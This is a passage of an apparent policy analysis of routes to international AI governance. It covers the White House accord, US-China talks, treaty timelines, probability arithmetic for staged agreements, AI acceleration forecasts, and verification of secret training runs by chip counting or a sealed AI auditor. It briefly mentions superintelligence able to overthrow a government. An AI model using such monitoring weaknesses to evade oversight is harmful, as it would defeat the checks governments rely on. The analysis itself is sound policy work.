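The White House Accord covers several of the companies missing from Paris. It began as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It had no deadlines at first, but SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

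This is the clearest case of an AI agreement gaining force, and it took a little over two months. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on time and give it too little access to find anything. Giving the accord legal force, which the White House has considered according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, would matter far more than another deadline.

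The accord is also purely American, though that may be an advantage. A government that rejects global control might still accept an agreement between auditors who already use similar methods at home. But officials might also argue that American audits have made international inspection unnecessary. Reformers could reduce that risk by asking now for audits that foreign governments could understand and check, before each country's auditors settle into their own methods.

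The American and Chinese governments have made some progress. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Along with the channel for AI incidents, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

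In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise is broader, but it is no easier to check. A practical next step would be for each government to say which decisions it counts as major and what a human must do before approving one. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped found, could either connect the two countries' allies or give each group a forum it prefers.

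### Whether the sequence is rising

Binding international law on AI exists, but it hardly covers the danger that an ideal authority would address. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence and lets governments choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The European Union's AI Act is stronger, because it requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines. But it is regional law and gives European officials no authority over a model that an American company uses only in the United States.

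More countries have become involved in AI governance since 2023, but the strongest commitments have not grown steadily stronger. Companies promised in 2024 not to build models whose risks they couldn't control, the 2025 summit added nothing comparable, and the agreements of autumn 2026 introduced audits and shutdown mechanisms but no common threshold for using them. No government has ever promised the others that it would limit its own most advanced AI projects. The widest agreements have also lost the two countries whose participation matters most, the United States and China, which both signed the first summit declaration but stayed out of the Paris Call.

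The recent rise still matters. The Call for Control, the American accord and the Paris Call all came within about fifty days, soon after the break-ins. This could be the start of spillover or a burst of activity that fades with the news, and ten weeks of evidence isn't enough to tell which. More useful evidence will come when an agreement requires someone to make a sacrifice, such as when an auditor asks a company to delay a profitable model, or when Washington and Beijing have to tell each other about an incident that one of them would rather hide.

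## How likely a staged route is to be finished in time

Suppose a staged route has five stages, and each has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the one before it has succeeded. The chance of completing the whole route is then about 17 per cent (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). If each stage has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of completing the route is 59 per cent. MIRI's draft has six stages, so at 90 per cent each, the chance of completing them all would be 53 per cent.

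Multiplying the chances of each stage is correct, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers, for instance by estimating the first stage and using the same figure for the rest. Suppose there is an even chance that Washington and Beijing are willing to cooperate. If they are, each stage has a 95 per cent chance of success, and if they aren't, 45 per cent. The first stage then has a 70 per cent chance overall. But governments that complete it are more likely to be willing ones, so the second stage has a 79 per cent chance, and the chance of completing all five is about 40 per cent. Completing a stage raises the odds for the next only if unwilling governments tend to fail the early stages. If they would sign a joint declaration as readily as willing ones, signing it is no evidence that they will complete the later stages.

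Reformers may also be able to skip stages. If each stage has a 70 per cent chance of success and two of the five turn out to be unnecessary, the overall chance doubles from 17 to 34 per cent. Or one crisis might deliver several stages at once. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis, and a 70 per cent chance that governments would respond by adopting the whole agreement, even if they had completed no stages. The overall chance is then about 33 per cent. If the crisis helps only governments that have already completed two stages, the figure is 22 per cent. A draft that governments could use without preparation would therefore be especially valuable. But a crisis may also start a race and end the route altogether.

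A staged route can reduce harm even if it is never finished. Suppose each of the first four stages prevents 5 units of harm and the last prevents 80. If each stage has a 70 per cent chance of being completed once the previous one is, the expected benefit is about 22 units, and 9 of them come from the first four stages. But if an early stage does harm on its own, as inspection without a cap might, the chance of getting stuck there reduces the route's expected benefit.

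None of these figures accounts for a deadline. Suppose each of the five stages is equally likely to take one year or three, so that the whole route takes ten years on average. Reformers who complete every stage will finish within seven years only if at most one stage takes three years, which happens 19 per cent of the time. If they have a 59 per cent chance of completing every stage, their chance of doing so within seven years is only 11 per cent.

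### The outside view

These numbers are invented, and the people who design a route may estimate the real ones poorly. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of judging a plan. People who take the *inside view* study the plan itself, its obstacles and how skilled people might overcome them, while those who take the *outside view* ignore most of these details and ask how similar projects turned out.

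*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) applies this distinction to plans for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Jewell and Cherp warn that adding detail about obstacles may make people more confident in a storyline by making it easier to imagine. A year-by-year scenario such as Plan A could have this effect on readers, even if it carefully lists what might go wrong.

Their remedy is a *feasibility space*, a chart that compares a proposed change with similar changes in the past. Researchers build one in five steps:

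1. Define the proposed change, including its scale and date.
2. Find past cases that resemble it.
3. Measure how far and how fast each case went, in terms that allow a fair comparison.
4. Chart the cases by the characteristics that affected their speed, such as the size of the country.
5. Place the proposal on the chart, and adjust for whatever is new about it.

Jewell and Cherp describe a chart of countries and regions that reduced their use of fossil fuels for electricity. It has zones for changes with several precedents, few precedents and none, and a separate zone for changes driven by a crisis. The researchers left out declines that followed a war or an economic collapse, since nobody proposes to cut emissions that way.

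Each phase of Australia's plan to replace coal power has a precedent for its speed. The early phase, from 2021 to 2029, would be about as fast as Britain's move away from coal between 1988 and 1998. The later phase would match Britain's pace between 2007 and 2017, and France's when it gave up oil-fired power after 1974. But Britain's move away from coal stalled for years between those two periods, and its demand for electricity was shrinking in the second, while France relied mainly on new nuclear plants. Australia expects neither falling demand nor nuclear power. A staged route to an AI authority could have the same weakness, with a precedent for the speed of every stage but none for completing them all without a pause.

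Critics of the method say that the future will differ from the past because policies will be stronger and technology cheaper. Jewell and Cherp reply that earlier transitions also had government support and falling costs, but were still slowed by vested interests and weak institutions. They accept that future transitions could be faster, but anyone who predicts this has to explain what will speed them up.

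They also ask who a change is feasible for. A study written for policymakers should treat the decisions its readers control as choices, and other people's decisions as constraints. If the American president asked about the odds of a joint declaration with China, the answer would depend mainly on China. If a campaigner in Nairobi asked, the answer would also have to include the chance that the president refuses.

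### How long treaties and agencies took

The table roughly applies this approach to international agreements. The last column gives when an AI agreement would enter into force if governments started in January 2027 and kept to the same timetable.

| Agreement | Start | In force | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | French proposal, May 1950 | July 1952 | 2 years 2 months | March 2029 |
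| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | August 2030 |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months | October 2030 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | First talks, November 1981 | June 1988 | 6 years 6 months | July 2033 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months | April 2035 |
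| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, April 1984 | April 1997 | 13 years | January 2040 |

The starting dates are debatable, since people had discussed most of these subjects for years beforehand. The INF Treaty is probably the closest match to an agreement between the United States and China, because two rivals gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks for more than a year, and after the treaty took effect, the two countries needed three more years to destroy the missiles.

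The fastest agreements required less of governments or were made between friendlier ones. The Coal and Steel Community had binding powers, but only over coal and steel, and its members were becoming allies. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no power to stop the American or Soviet weapons programmes. Negotiators began work on a test ban in 1958. They settled the text of the 1963 treaty in under two weeks, partly because it left out underground tests and so did not require a deal on inspections, and it came into force that October.

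On a chart like Jewell and Cherp's, a body that collects evidence or sets standards would have several precedents that were set up within four years. Mutual inspection between rivals would have few precedents, and those took longer. An authority able to close a great power's AI project would have none. Cases that the climate researchers would exclude are also relevant to reformers who rely on a crisis. During and just after the Second World War, the Allied powers took about two years to go from jointly promising to create the United Nations to bringing its Charter into force, but the strongest of them kept a veto.

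The table is also too encouraging because it lists only agreements that entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still hasn't entered into force. Even a protocol to an existing treaty can be slow. Governments adopted one on the illegal tobacco trade in 2012, and it came into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. A proper estimate would also count the failures, which is difficult because many proposals fail before anyone records them.

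### Whether a finished agreement works

An agreement can take force and achieve little. Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The studies covered 53 treaties, and the team could combine the results of about 82 of them, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

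Hoffman's team found that the treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. It found no such progress for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some of those treaties may have done harm. The team also found that treaties with enforcement worked better, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement.

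These are averages, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded in a field where most treaties don't. The evidence on enforcement is also only a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case adding penalties to another treaty would help less than the comparison suggests. Even so, the review gives reason to doubt the early stages of most AI plans, which consist largely of transparency measures such as annual reports and shared test results. These may be useful preparation for a later agreement with penalties, but a route that stopped there might change very little.

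Some researchers are more optimistic about softer methods. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* cites international relations research in which various mechanisms secured compliance even with "soft" law. But under the existing health rules it describes, governments mostly report on themselves, outside evaluation is voluntary, and some states refused to share data or medicines in past emergencies.

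Enforcement makes an agreement more likely to work but less likely to be adopted. Suppose a treaty without penalties has a 40 per cent chance of adoption and, once adopted, a 10 per cent chance of preventing a dangerous project. Its overall chance of preventing the project is 4 per cent. If adding penalties cut the chance of adoption to 15 per cent but raised the chance of working to 40 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 6 per cent. If penalties instead cut the chance of adoption below 10 per cent, the treaty without them would be the better choice.

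### What 335 people rated

The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, has collected expert opinion on how to govern AGI. It first gathered the views of 55 AI leaders on 22 questions. Then 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The project often uses a "Real-Time Delphi", a survey that stays open for weeks so that participants can change their answers after reading each other's arguments.

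According to the publisher's description of Glenn (2025), *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a book by the project's chief executive, the panel "rated and commented on" the models. These ratings are opinions about designs, so an expert could give an inspectorate with strong powers the highest mark and still think it has no chance of existing by 2035. The panel also included many people with careers in diplomacy or future studies, who may be more hopeful about international bodies than the officials who would have to approve one.

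The project's last phase consists of five scenarios that run to 2035, ranging from failure to success. They describe how something could happen, not how likely it is, so they aren't forecasts either. To estimate the odds of a staged route, researchers could ask the same panel a chain of dated questions. For example, will the United States and China exchange confidential reports on their strongest models by the end of 2028? If they do, will they admit each other's inspectors by the end of 2031? The answers would supply the conditional probabilities needed for the arithmetic, and people could check the early ones within a few years.

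### AI's pace

A ten-year route might have been fast enough if AI had kept to its earlier pace. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

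The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

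Suppose dangerous systems were eight years away at the old pace. They would be nearly six years away at 1.4 times that pace, four years at twice the pace, and less than three at 2.9 times. If the pace is double now and doubles again every year, they would be about two years and three months away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

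Forecasters disagree mainly about that compounding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three of them in November. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brings together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports one DeepMind founder's view, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports another's.

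| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 per cent before 2029 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
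| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The figures are for different events, so they aren't directly comparable. But Kokotajlo and Erdil do disagree about whether AI systems will rapidly improve their successors even with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects this to happen, while Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

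Past forecasts give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But eighteen months is a short test, and people who were right about near-term benchmarks may be wrong about superintelligence. Superforecasters might still better predict whether governments will sign a treaty.

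If an AI agreement followed the INF Treaty's timetable, it would arrive well after the dates that Legg, Kokotajlo and Hassabis think likely, and about seven years before Erdil's median. A slower route of five two-year stages would end in December 2036. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of finishing in time is about 35 per cent for someone who gives 60 per cent odds that dangerous systems will arrive after that date, and 9 per cent for someone who gives 15 per cent odds. The result therefore depends more on which forecaster is right than on whether each stage has an 85 or a 90 per cent chance.

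But Christiano's figure assumes that nobody slows down, and a staged route could postpone the deadline by including a step that slows AI before the other stages are ready. A limit that delayed dangerous systems by two years would give reformers time for one more stage, even if the limit could never last.

### Whether waiting helps

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI. In his introduction to the conversation, Patel says that if developers paused now, people would still not understand what was at stake. As AI becomes more capable, more officials will see for themselves what it can do, and a treaty that is hopeless today might pass easily in three years. Early attempts could waste reformers' credibility.

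The reasons to resist limits on AI will also grow as companies earn more from their models and armed forces come to depend on them. American officials became less willing to give up the atomic bomb once they had it, although few people understood the danger better. More capable AI will probably increase both the fear of it and the desire to keep it, and nobody knows which will grow faster in Washington or Beijing.

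Waiting might make verification easier. Analysts could use better AI to compare satellite images, electricity use and shipping records for signs of a hidden data centre. Two rivals could also agree on a model that would read a company's training records in a sealed facility, report only whether a run had broken the limit, and then be erased, so that no human inspector would leave with secrets. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the model, and nobody can yet prove that about a large AI system. A cheat could also use AI to forge the records.

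Other changes will make control harder. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that AI will start improving itself rapidly, AI hardware will spread, and the chip supply chain will lose its bottlenecks. Any of these could rule out a reliable monitoring system. Progress in algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed for a secret training run. If a dangerous run takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, a secret project would need about 32,000 H100 chips to complete it in a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the project would need about 1,200 chips after three years and 43 after six. By the sixth year, inspectors would be looking for hardware that fits in a large cupboard instead of a warehouse. If AI doubled the pace of this progress, the project would need only 43 chips after three years.

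Reformers who wait are therefore betting that political will grows faster than control becomes less likely to work. Suppose governments have a 5 per cent chance of accepting strong control in 2027, and it would have an 80 per cent chance of working. The chance of both is 4 per cent. By 2029 the figures might be 20 and 60 per cent, for a combined 12 per cent, and by 2033 they might be 60 and 5 per cent, for a combined 3 per cent. With these numbers, the best of the three years is 2029, when support has grown but control is still likely to work. Reformers can't know the best year in advance, but they usually don't have to choose just one, because a failed attempt in 2027 rarely prevents another in 2029.

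Some steps can wait for political will because delay does not make them harder. Governments can negotiate voting rules as well in 2029 as in 2027, for example. Steps that keep control possible are more urgent. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The pause would slow the fall in the number of chips a secret project needs. Counting chips is also urgent. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles in the next year, half of the chips that inspectors would have to account for in December 2027 do not exist yet. Governments could record those chips as they leave the factory, but they will have to search for any they miss.
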